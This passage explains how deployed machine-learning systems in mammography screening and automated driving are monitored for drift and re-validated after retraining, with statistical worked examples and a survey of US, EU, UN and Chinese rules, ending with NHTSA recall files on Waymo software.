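$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.80\times0.20}}{0.90-0.80}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

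The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it takes about 8,600 screens to accumulate 69 cancers. A service that screens 1,000 women a week would need almost nine weeks, plus the time for diagnosis. By then the system would have missed about seven cancers that it would previously have found, and there would still be a one-in-five chance that the test would not detect the fall. To detect a fall to 0.85, the hospital would need about 250 cancers, or 31,500 screens.

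A cancer that both the system and the radiologists miss is counted only when a later scan or symptoms reveal it. If the hospital uses the 36-month follow-up that Schurz and colleagues recommend, it has to wait three years after the last of these screens for the final count.

Disagreement between the system and a radiologist can be measured much sooner. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common monitoring method was to compare past AI results with radiologists' reports by hand, and statistical methods were much rarer. This comparison treats the report as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the radiologist and the system both make. It may also miss mistakes if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report.

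The comparison is not possible if the AI works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which considers such systems in the United Kingdom, suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal. The sample needs to be random because reviewing only doubtful cases would not show how often the AI is wrong with high confidence.

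### Setting the alarm limit

An alarm threshold has to allow for random variation, which depends on the sample size. The population stability index (PSI), a popular drift measure, compares two histograms, and engineers often set its alarm threshold at 0.2 whatever the sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, using income records with 14 features. With 50 records a day, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised false alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none.

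With ten bins and *n* new records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n*. For 50 records that is 0.18, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. In Singh's simulation, MMD rarely raised false alarms, but it also almost never detected a shift in a single feature. Its good detection rate in Badea and colleagues' X-ray experiment therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of data or change.

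Frequent testing causes further false alarms even if each test is sound. A test at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year if engineers run it daily, and more if they test each camera or hospital separately. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms but makes real drift harder to detect. Engineers can also use control charts that accumulate small deviations over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several uses of these charts in medical imaging.

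With very large samples, a test can detect changes too small to matter, so Lu and colleagues set their limit on the size of the difference. With about 20,000 test scenarios, their classifier has to beat chance by at least one percentage point after allowing for sampling error. The Mayo Clinic bases its limits for weekly counts on earlier years and its limits for image settings on the data used to develop each algorithm. Such limits have to allow for ordinary variation, such as the weekly changes in the mix of women in the London screening trial.

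Some alert limits have no statistical basis. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes engineers who choose rules by personal judgement, such as an alert when a customer group's share changes by more than ten percent. They often record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes, so a colleague who inherits the alert may not know what it was for.

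### Who has to act?

Software in a car has to respond within seconds, for example by slowing down or handing control to the driver, whereas in a hospital people usually respond. At the Mayo Clinic, IT staff receive emails about software crashes, the monitoring team examines weekly charts, and a committee requires a yearly review of each algorithm.

This arrangement detected that two algorithms' weekly runs had dropped to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so they no longer reached the algorithm. Another algorithm, which outlines blood vessels in the head and neck, crashed repeatedly, but each case looked different. The yearly review traced the crashes to large images and thin slices, which were common on a new type of CT scanner. Without the algorithm's output, specialists typically needed 44 minutes per case instead of 19. Cook and colleagues report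 no drop in diagnostic accuracy, so their experience is better evidence that monitoring catches broken connections and crashes than that it catches wrong answers.

Other hospitals may have nobody to do this work. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed said that a lack of time and money was one of the biggest difficulties, along with uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products. Some said that vendors could not meaningfully monitor their own systems. Some emphasised the radiologist's duty of care, while others wanted vendors to share the responsibility. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) reports that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator have a plan for surveillance after release.

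Practitioners in the studies that Leest and colleagues reviewed complained that they received so many alerts that they stopped trusting them. They also had to work out by hand whether the cause was a real change in the world or a fault in the data pipeline. Naveed and colleagues find that research often overlooks such difficulties, and that there are few automated tools that users can adapt to their own systems.

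### Early warning or direct evidence of harm?

Some of this evidence favours monitoring harm directly. Leest and colleagues conclude that drift can be harmless and that some failures do not appear as drift, and the X-ray experiments support both points. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adds that aggregate monitoring rarely explains why a particular clinical failure happened. It proposes that hospitals reconstruct individual cases, as surgeons do in conferences about deaths and complications. These reviews can reveal problems that no monitor was designed to measure, but they begin only after an error or a near miss.

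The argument for early warning is that waiting for proof leads to about seven additional missed cancers in the screening example. A feature test needs only 200 recent images. A few false alarms a year are tolerable if an engineer can check each one in an hour, for instance by looking for a software upgrade. They are much more disruptive if each one stops a screening service or makes a car hand control to its driver.

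Early warnings therefore seem worth having in screening, provided that an alarm leads to an investigation before any correction. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that adjusting a model for a change in how common a disease is, when the images have changed instead, may make calibration and clinical performance drastically worse. Some routine labelling is necessary even when there are no alarms, because nothing else can reveal concept drift.

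The case for relying on label-free warnings is weaker in driving, where a maker can pay annotators for labels instead of waiting for a diagnosis. A sample of 69 pedestrians from separate scenes is enough to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.80, and annotators could probably label them in a day. The sample has to include frames in which the detector reported nobody, or the misses will not appear. Smaller falls require more labels, and the same formula gives about 690 pedestrians for the winter drop from 0.912 to 0.884.

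## How is a retrained model re-validated?

Suppose labelled samples confirm the winter drop, and the maker of the hypothetical pedestrian detector retrains it with more night images. The maker then has to re-validate it, which means collecting new evidence that the changed system meets its specification. A careful update has six steps.

| Step | What engineers do | What it checks in the specification |
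|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | List the requirements, tests and safety arguments that the change affects | Which of the six parts still apply |
| Choice of tests | Select recorded, simulated and real-world tests | Whether the test data cover the operational design domain |
| Comparison | Score the old and new models on the same cases | Labelling rules, metric and acceptance threshold |
| Shadow mode | Run the new model on live inputs without acting on its outputs | Whether the test data still resemble real conditions |
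| Staged release | Give the new version to a few cars or hospitals first | Whether the whole system performs its task |
| Rollback | Restore the old version if the new one causes trouble | Whether the old version still meets the specification |

### Does an alarm justify an update?

A drift alarm shows that the data have changed, but not that a retrained model will do better. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied this problem in software that detects attacks on computer networks. In some of their controlled experiments, always installing the retrained classifier gave worse results than never updating.

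They traced the average harm to the new classifier having to use the old one's scaling of the input values and having learned from about a quarter as many examples. Raising the number of training examples from 512 to 2,000 per class improved the outcome of updates under gradual drift by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. A perception team could create similar problems by training only on a few recent winter images, or by keeping image settings that suited the old model.

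Testing each new classifier before installing it helped when the classifier had these handicaps, but otherwise had no detectable benefit on average. In 13 replays of real traffic in time order, always updating never did worse than never updating. These results concern average accuracy, but a car's safety depends partly on failures too rare to affect an average, so they don't justify skipping the tests.

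### What does the change affect?

In the doctoral thesis *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Chalmers University of Technology), Nouri (2026) puts impact analysis at the start of every update. The thesis uses "DevSafeOps" to mean rapid cycles of development and operation that include the necessary safety work. In the impact analysis, engineers follow recorded links from the changed item to everything that depends on it. For example, the links from a changed safety goal lead to the technical requirements derived from it.

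Impact analysis can save a lot of work with ordinary software, because changing one function leaves the code of the others as it was. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a network, so the maker needs to repeat the daytime tests even if it adds only night images. Impact analysis can therefore rule out rechecking only for items that do not depend on the weights, such as the labelling rules or the distance the car needs to stop.

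The analysis also has to cover every version of the requirements. An engineering manager interviewed for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* said that crash-safety tests, once common to all of Europe, are now "fine-tuned for each and every country". A maker that sells the same retrained model in several countries may have to check it against each country's tests.

### Choosing the tests

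Every simulator treats some part of the system as perfect. Nouri compares two simulators, esmini and CARLA. Esmini assumes perfect perception, so it can test a planner but not a retrained detector. CARLA simulates camera, lidar and radar data, so it can test the detector, but it treats the sensors as ideal. Tests with real cars avoid these simplifications but are slow and expensive.

Engineers can also reuse a recorded drive by rendering it from a new viewpoint. Nouri tested 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. When the viewpoint moved 10 metres along the road, precision and sensitivity on the rendered images stayed above 80%. When it moved 3 metres sideways, some measures fell below 60%. If a detector misses a car in such a view, the rendering may be the cause. Nouri suggests that these images may be acceptable for testing if engineers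 stay within measured limits.

A retrained model can also be tested on images that the old model had difficulty with on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) suggests storing the images that a monitor flagged and using them to test later versions. These images can be used to check that known problems have gone away, but not to estimate a failure rate, because they are not a random sample. If the set contains only images that the old model got wrong, the old model scores zero on it, so any replacement will look at least as good.

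### A frozen test set or a fresh one?

A frozen test set lets engineers compare every new model with all earlier ones, but it gradually stops resembling current streets. Teams also overfit to it when they use it to choose between models. If a team tests 20 equally good versions of a detector on 10,000 objects, and any two versions differ in correctness on 2.8% of the objects, chance alone will make the best-scoring version look about 0.2 percentage points better than it is. The inflation is worse if engineers study the failures on the test set and collect similar training images. New training drives may also pass through the streets in the test set, and the model can then memorise those streets.

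A refreshed test set reflects current conditions and contains cases that nobody has tuned the model on. However, a score on the new set is not comparable with an older score on the old set, so a maker can keep both sets and score both models on each. For example, the retrained detector might find 93% of pedestrians by day and 86% at night, compared with 94% and 80% for the old one.

| | Frozen set, 20% at night | Refreshed set, 40% at night |
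|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Retrained model | 0.916 | 0.902 |

If each release report used only the newest test set, sensitivity would appear to fall from 0.912 to 0.902, although the retrained model is better on both sets. With only the frozen set, the maker would see a small gain and might not realise that the old model no longer met the requirement. The retrained model is slightly worse by day, which the maker could not tell from the overall score on either set.

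The same approach works for labels, as in the scooter example, where the maker scored both models under both rules. If the test set and the labelling rule change together, a complete comparison needs eight scores, one for each combination of model, test set and rule. The maker also has to keep the old model in working order, along with its image processing and decision threshold. Once a frozen set is too old to be useful, the maker can score one last release on both the old and new sets, then retire the old set, so that later scores can be linked to the earlier ones.

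### Is the new model really better?

In the earlier 10,000-object example, retraining produced 160 positive and 120 negative flips. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance:

$$\frac{(160-120)^2}{160+120} = 5.7$$

If flips in both directions were equally likely, a McNemar statistic this large would occur about 1.7% of the time (p ≈ 0.017), which supports a net gain. Treating 92.0% and 92.4% as results from two separate samples would give p ≈ 0.29, which is no evidence of a gain. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it leaves out the 9,720 objects that both models got right or both got wrong.

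The test uses only the total numbers of positive and negative flips, so it does not show which objects the new model has lost. It also assumes independent cases. If each flip lasted for four consecutive frames of the same object, only 40 positive and 30 negative flips would be independent. The statistic would fall to 1.4 (p ≈ 0.23), and the gain would no longer be statistically significant.

A maker may be content to show that the new model is not much worse. In a non-inferiority test, engineers choose the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before they see the results. With *b* positive flips, *c* negative flips and *N* cases, the lower 95% limit for the change in sensitivity is approximately

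$$\frac{b-c}{N} - 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}$$

The model passes if this limit is a gain, or a loss smaller than the margin. For the whole test set, the limit is a gain of about 0.1 percentage points, so the model passes with any margin.

Subgroups are harder to validate. If the set contains 100 wheelchair users, and the new model misses four that the old one found but finds four that the old one missed, both models find the same number. But the confidence limit is a loss of 4.7 points, so the new model fails if the largest allowed loss is 2 points. For an equally good model to have an 80% chance of passing, the maker would need about 1,240 wheelchair users. If the maker tested 20 separate subgroups, each with an 80% chance of passing, the model would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. The maker has to collect much more data or reserve strict margins for the groups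 where a failure would do the most harm.

Margins can also add up. If the test allows each release's sensitivity to be 1 point lower than the previous one's, sensitivity could fall by 10 points over ten releases without any model failing. Comparing each release with both its predecessor and a fixed reference version prevents this.

The new model also has to meet the acceptance threshold itself. The retrained detector scored 0.902 on the 10,000 pedestrians in the refreshed set, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.897. The detector meets "at least 0.90" if the requirement applies to the measured score, but not if the maker has to show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity is at least 0.90. The specification should state which of these it requires.

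### How many cases show that failures are rare?

If a system fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the probability that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is 0.999ⁿ. This drops below 5% at about 3,000 cases:

$$0.999^{n} < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

If a retrained model passes 3,000 independent test cases without a failure, the maker can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one failure occurs, the maker needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. Thousands of frames showing the same 100 pedestrians do not count as thousands of independent cases.

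For the lane-keeping function described earlier, the failure probability had to be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing this by driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. A maker who retrains every month could not finish before the next version replaced the model, so for targets like this, the maker has to rely partly on other evidence, such as independent safeguards in the car or results from earlier versions.

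### Shadow mode

*The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2025), a review of 62 studies, describes shadow mode as a way to collect evidence for the safety case under real operating conditions. *Deep Learning Approaches for 3D Medical Scene Completion* (2026) adds that engineers can find regressions by analysing where the retrained and deployed models disagree.

Counting flips also takes less labelling, because annotators need to label only the objects on which the two models disagree. If the models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so there is no flip. In the 10,000-object example, annotators would label about 280 objects, or slightly more if the models sometimes give different wrong answers. But these labels can't give the overall sensitivity, because they leave out pedestrians that both models missed.

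Shadow mode can also reveal a bad decision threshold, as it did for the mammography system in London. For a car, shadow mode cannot show how the new model would drive, because the old model is in control and the new one never encounters the situations that its own braking would create. Simulation can provide some of this evidence. According to Nouri and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo has used simulation to work out what its software would have done if a test driver had not taken over.

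### Staged release and rollback

A maker can then run a canary release, which installs the new version in a small, random group of cars, or an A/B test, which chooses the users by specific criteria. Either approach limits the damage from a bad update, but a small group provides little evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they cover 7,000 hours in a week. A week without failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,300 hours. That much driving is enough to catch software that crashes often, but not a detector that causes a collision once in a million hours.

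If the new version causes trouble, the maker can restore the old one, but this doesn't bring back the conditions in which the old one passed its tests. In the winter example, a rollback returns sensitivity to 0.884, which is below the requirement, so the maker may also have to restrict night driving until a better model is ready. The old detector may no longer work well with the current tracker or brakes, so engineers should test that combination before they need to roll back.

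The update process can itself go wrong. Nouri and colleagues note that the safety report of Ike, a company that developed self-driving trucks, recommends including incomplete updates and wrong software versions in the safety analysis.

### What driving companies report

Waymo has published the most detailed recent account of a release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's approval guidelines, which contain 12 criteria. Waymo says the criteria combine several kinds of evidence because no single metric can establish safety (reprinted in CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). Each criterion informs both the decision to approve a release and the wider safety case.

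Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo applies this process before it enters new areas, adopts new vehicle platforms or makes major software upgrades. Someone therefore has to decide whether a retrained detector counts as a major upgrade. As with revised labelling rules, it would be safer to base that decision on the change's measured effect than on how small its developers thought it was. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

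Other companies describe individual steps in voluntary safety reports, which Nouri and colleagues reviewed. Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, tests its latest build each week against the current stable version and adopts it if safety has improved significantly. This criterion is stricter than non-inferiority, but a company that tests 52 builds a year at the 5% significance level can expect two or three apparent improvements even if no build is better. AutoX reports that simulation and hardware tests allowed it to update its software within two days. Aurora simulated more than two million left turns before its software made one on a real road.

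These are the companies' own accounts, and some are several years old. They cover testing much better than the decisions that come before it. Nouri identifies only one report on requirements engineering and one on safety analysis. The accounts are therefore reasonable evidence that companies test their updates, but weak evidence about how companies decide which earlier results still apply.

### How much of the old evidence still counts?

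The cautious approach is to repeat the entire validation after retraining. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, argues that evidence for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Retraining seems to be such a change, since models with equal scores on one test can behave differently in other conditions. But repeating the validation takes time, and cars continue to use the old model in the meantime. Nouri and colleagues cite an estimate that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, and they expect a new feature to take longer.

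The alternative is to reuse whatever the impact analysis shows to be unaffected. This is easier if the safety case separates claims about the model from claims about everything else. AMLAS, a method published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provides such a structure. It has six stages, and each produces evidence for one part of the safety argument:

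1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the safety argument.
2. Derive safety requirements for the model from those of the system.
3. Collect data for development and testing, and justify their suitability.
4. Train the model and justify the design choices.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Integrate the model into the system and test them together.

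Borg and colleagues followed this method for their emergency-braking system and report that it requires 34 pieces of evidence. If the maker of the invented detector adds night images, most of the evidence from stages 1 and 2 can stay. Stage 3 needs an update for the new data, and stages 4 to 6 need new results. AMLAS covers only models trained offline on labelled data (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023), so it does not cover a model that keeps learning while the car is driving.

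Salay and colleagues designed their safety-case template to accommodate retraining. Its claims depend on the perception task, except for the limits on how often the model fails in each kind of situation, which depend on the model. After retraining, engineers measure those limits again on the existing test data, and software recalculates the higher-level claims. This makes updates much less work, but it also carries over any hidden assumptions, such as those about how long misses last.

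It is also possible to work out how far old test results carry over. The new model can fail only where the old one also failed or where there is a negative flip, so

$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{old right, new wrong})$$

If each probability on the right is below 1 in 2,000, the new model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. Showing this for negative flips takes about 6,000 independent cases without one, and shadow mode can supply these cases with few labels. If each limit has 95% confidence, the combined limit has at least 90%. But with the 1.2% negative flip rate from the earlier example, the formula would give a limit of 1.25%, which is too high to be useful here. Old results are therefore most valuable when retraining changes very few answers. They also have to hold in current conditions, which they may not if drift was the reason for retraining.

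A third approach keeps updating the safety case with data from the road. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs). These are measurements with thresholds that engineers attach to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warnings, such as an increase in low-confidence detections. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) presents SPIs as a way to replace assumptions about the world with observations.

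Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, show how an indicator could change confidence in a claim. Their detector found 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106. From *r* successes and *s* failures, they calculate

$$\text{belief}=\frac{r}{r+s+2}=0.956,\qquad \text{disbelief}=\frac{s}{r+s+2}=0.043,\qquad \text{uncertainty}=\frac{2}{r+s+2}=0.001$$

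Uncertainty is then added because the quality of the test data is not fully known. In operation, a monitor checks whether the share of cones missed in each frame exceeds a limit. Belief in the claim rises gradually during periods without violations and drops immediately after a violation. This rule departs from standard Bayesian updating so that confidence responds quickly to danger.

The demonstration ran in a simulator, which has a record of where every cone is. A car on the road has no record of the cones it missed, so it would need a different indicator or later labelling. The starting belief, 0.956, is also almost the same as the measured sensitivity, 95.7%, and it would be the same whether the requirement was 94%, which the test results support, or 97%, which they contradict.

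Field indicators can't replace testing before release, because a new model has no field record. If the maker carries over its belief about the old model after retraining, the safety case wrongly counts the old model's driving as the new model's. Starting again from complete uncertainty avoids this but discards road data about conditions that have not changed, such as how often cars meet pedestrians at night.

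Reuse by impact analysis is therefore easiest to justify for evidence that does not depend on the model's outputs. For everything else, the maker should rerun the tests by default, which takes fairly little effort once the labelled data exist. Skipping a rerun is reasonable if the maker has shown that flips are extremely rare. Field indicators are most useful after release, when they can reveal a false assumption behind the tests of every version.

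Nouri used language models to speed up hazard analysis and programming, with experts reviewing the results, but opposes automating the safety argument with current models. Writing the argument is the last chance to notice missing evidence, and a fluent summary could hide the gap. The thesis leaves to future research how to keep the safety argument up to date as systems change repeatedly, and how to prevent regressions as models learn from new data.

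## What do laws and standards require when a model changes?

A maker who has re-validated a retrained model may still need outside approval to release it, depending on the product and the country. The table compares the main rules as of December 2026.

| Rules | Which changes count | Who decides | Evidence due | Does drift alone trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and major changes of intended use | The maker first, then the regulator for changes that count | A new submission, or the tests in a plan cleared earlier | Only reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
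| Medical devices, EU | Substantial changes to the maker's quality system or range of devices; for the highest-risk devices, any that could affect safety or performance | The maker first, then an independent assessor | Updated technical documents | Monitoring, and reports of significant upward trends in incidents |
| High-risk AI, EU (not yet in application) | Unplanned changes that affect compliance, and changes of purpose | The maker, with an independent assessor for some products | A new conformity assessment | Monitoring, and correction if the system no longer complies |
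| Vehicles, UN rules | Those that affect a function covered by the vehicle's approval | The maker first, then the approval authority | Records of every update, and new tests where needed | Field reports for automated driving |
| Vehicles, US | None needs advance approval | The maker, though the regulator can investigate and order a recall | A description of any safety defect and its remedy | A recall, if the result is a safety defect |
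| Vehicles, China | All over-the-air updates | The industry ministry, and the market regulator for recalls | A filing before release | A recall, if the result is a defect |

Under most of these rules, the maker is the first to judge whether a change is significant, so it has a reason to call a change minor, like the team that calls every labelling revision a correction.

### Change control plans in the United States

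Most screening software in the United States reaches the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker has to make a new submission. Otherwise, it records why no new submission is needed and releases the update.

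Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, offers another route. The maker describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. For the invented screening model, whose scores all rose by 0.5 after a software upgrade, they might contain the following:

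- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as setting a new decision threshold after an upgrade to the mammography machine.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, make the change, test it and release it. It could require at least 150 local cancers and set limits for sensitivity and false positives.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, for instance that a threshold suited to one make of machine misses cancers on another.

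Under the plan, the maker can release a new threshold without another submission, but only if it passes the planned tests. The maker can't use the plan for a change it doesn't describe, and revising the plan usually requires a new submission.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, although section 515C is. The FDA issued the final text in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) finds in *Small Change* that its description of which changes suit a plan differs little from the earlier draft's, but that it now covers all AI-enabled software functions, not only machine learning. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that it also includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

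The FDA authorised an imaging device with such a plan in February 2020, before section 515C existed. The device, Caption Guidance, is software that helps a user take ultrasound images of the heart. The regulation for that type of device requires a protocol for future changes, including the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing them. More recently, the FDA cleared K254131, a device that processes radiological images. In the clearance letter, the FDA states that it reviewed and cleared the plan along with the device, and that changes consistent with the plan need no new notification.

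According to FDA slides on section 515C, a plan may cover planned changes only if the device remains safe and effective without any of them. At its original threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women in north-east Scotland. On a strict reading of the rule, a maker could not get such a system cleared for the machines there by promising to recalibrate it later, because it would need the recalibration from the first day.

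In the Scottish case, the hospital's machines changed but Mia did not, so US rules would not have required a new submission. Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a jump in false alarms may not count as any of these. The FDA can impose extra conditions on a type of device, and FDA slides on generative AI give a performance monitoring plan as an example. A maker can also write monitoring into its change control plan.

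### Medical devices in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent assessor called a notified body checks most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The maker must tell the notified body in advance about substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, the maker also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance.

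The regulation has no direct counterpart to the American plan. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would let a maker and its notified body agree on a similar plan.

European law gives drift more weight, at least on paper. Makers must collect data on a device throughout its lifetime and report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects that could upset the balance of benefit and risk. A doubling of false alarms might qualify, but the maker chooses the statistical method and observation period in its own surveillance plan.

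### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a maker to assess a high-risk system before sale and to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the purpose for which the maker assessed the system also counts.

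The exemption for planned changes resembles the FDA's approach. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act states explicitly that changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A company that retrains its model offline every few months has to rely on the shorter wording in the definition, which is less clear about how much detail is required. If the company writes only "We will retrain on new images," it has foreseen the retraining, but not a new model that performs worse on dense breasts.

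Among other things, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions. If retraining lowers sensitivity below the declared figure, it is hard to argue that compliance is unaffected. If average sensitivity rises but the new model misses cancers that the old one found, the effect on compliance is unclear, because the Act sets no limit on such errors, known as negative flips.

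Drift alone is not a substantial modification, because the definition requires a change to the AI system. The maker must still monitor the system's compliance throughout its lifetime, and correct, withdraw or disable it if it does not comply.

These obligations do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that it took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometric identification. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment by an independent body, such as most screening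 software. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

This part of the Act largely doesn't apply to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval law. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI.

### Vehicle approval under UN rules

The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and many other countries apply vehicle regulations written at the United Nations. Under these regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it is sold. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, extends this approval system to software updates in two layers.

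An authority audits the maker's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. The procedures must record which software version each vehicle has, which systems depend on each other, and whether an update is safe. The maker then checks whether each update affects any function covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the maker must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and must give the approved software a new identification number.

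Suppose the hypothetical pedestrian detector is part of an approved emergency-braking system. Retraining clearly matters to the approval if the car might no longer pass the braking tests. If the new model is worse only in conditions those tests leave out, the maker may conclude that the approval does not need to be extended. The approval, like a frozen test set, would then fail to reveal the decline.

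Automated driving brings further duties. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires an audit of how the maker manages safety over the vehicle's life. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires field reports, including prompt reports of serious safety problems. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to its parent body for adoption. The draft combines an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests and in-service reporting. Field reports can reveal that a model has become unsafe without being updated, which an approval system based only on updates would miss.

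### China's rules on over-the-air updates

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and its market regulator issued a joint notice on connected vehicles. It requires manufacturers to file each over-the-air update with the ministry before sending it to vehicles. If the update changes a vehicle's main technical parameters, they must first obtain an amended product approval. The notice also forbids them from using updates to conceal defects or avoid responsibility for them.

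China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like UN Regulation 156, it sets requirements for both the maker's update procedures and the vehicle, such as the ability to recover from a failed installation. If a model gets worse because the streets have changed, the maker does not have to file anything, because it has not made an update. It must still recall defective vehicles, including when the fix is a software change.

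### Safety recalls in the United States

No federal agency in the United States approves a car's software before release. Automakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which do not specify how sensitive a detector must be. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it. Companies that operate automated vehicles must also report certain crashes.

The notification form has fields for the defect, the chronology and the difference between the old part and the new one, but none for how the maker tested the remedy. Waymo owns all of its affected vehicles, so it can install a fix across its fleet before it files anything. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo describes collisions with gates and chains that arose from how the software detected the object or responded to it. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 26 December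 2024 but did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. It wrote that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figures.

A recall can also change the permitted operating conditions instead of the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns an empty Waymo car that met a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo excluded more weather conditions and locations from the car's permitted scope of operation. No particular release had introduced the fault, so a rule triggered only by updates would not have caught it. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

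### School buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the clearest case of an update that caused a failure. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the update, when a car was waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on before the bus had turned its lights off or retracted its stop arm.

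The failure came from a new prediction method combined with older features that had caused no such problem before. Testing the prediction method alone might not have revealed it. Waymo does not blame perception in the file, but a new detector can cause a similar problem in braking software tuned to the old detector's errors.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The file records that the release followed "successful validation" but gives no tests, number of bus encounters or acceptance threshold.

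NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a media report of a single incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Before the recall, Topka, who directs the agency's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. In her message, she mentioned a letter listing 19 incidents in Austin, Texas.

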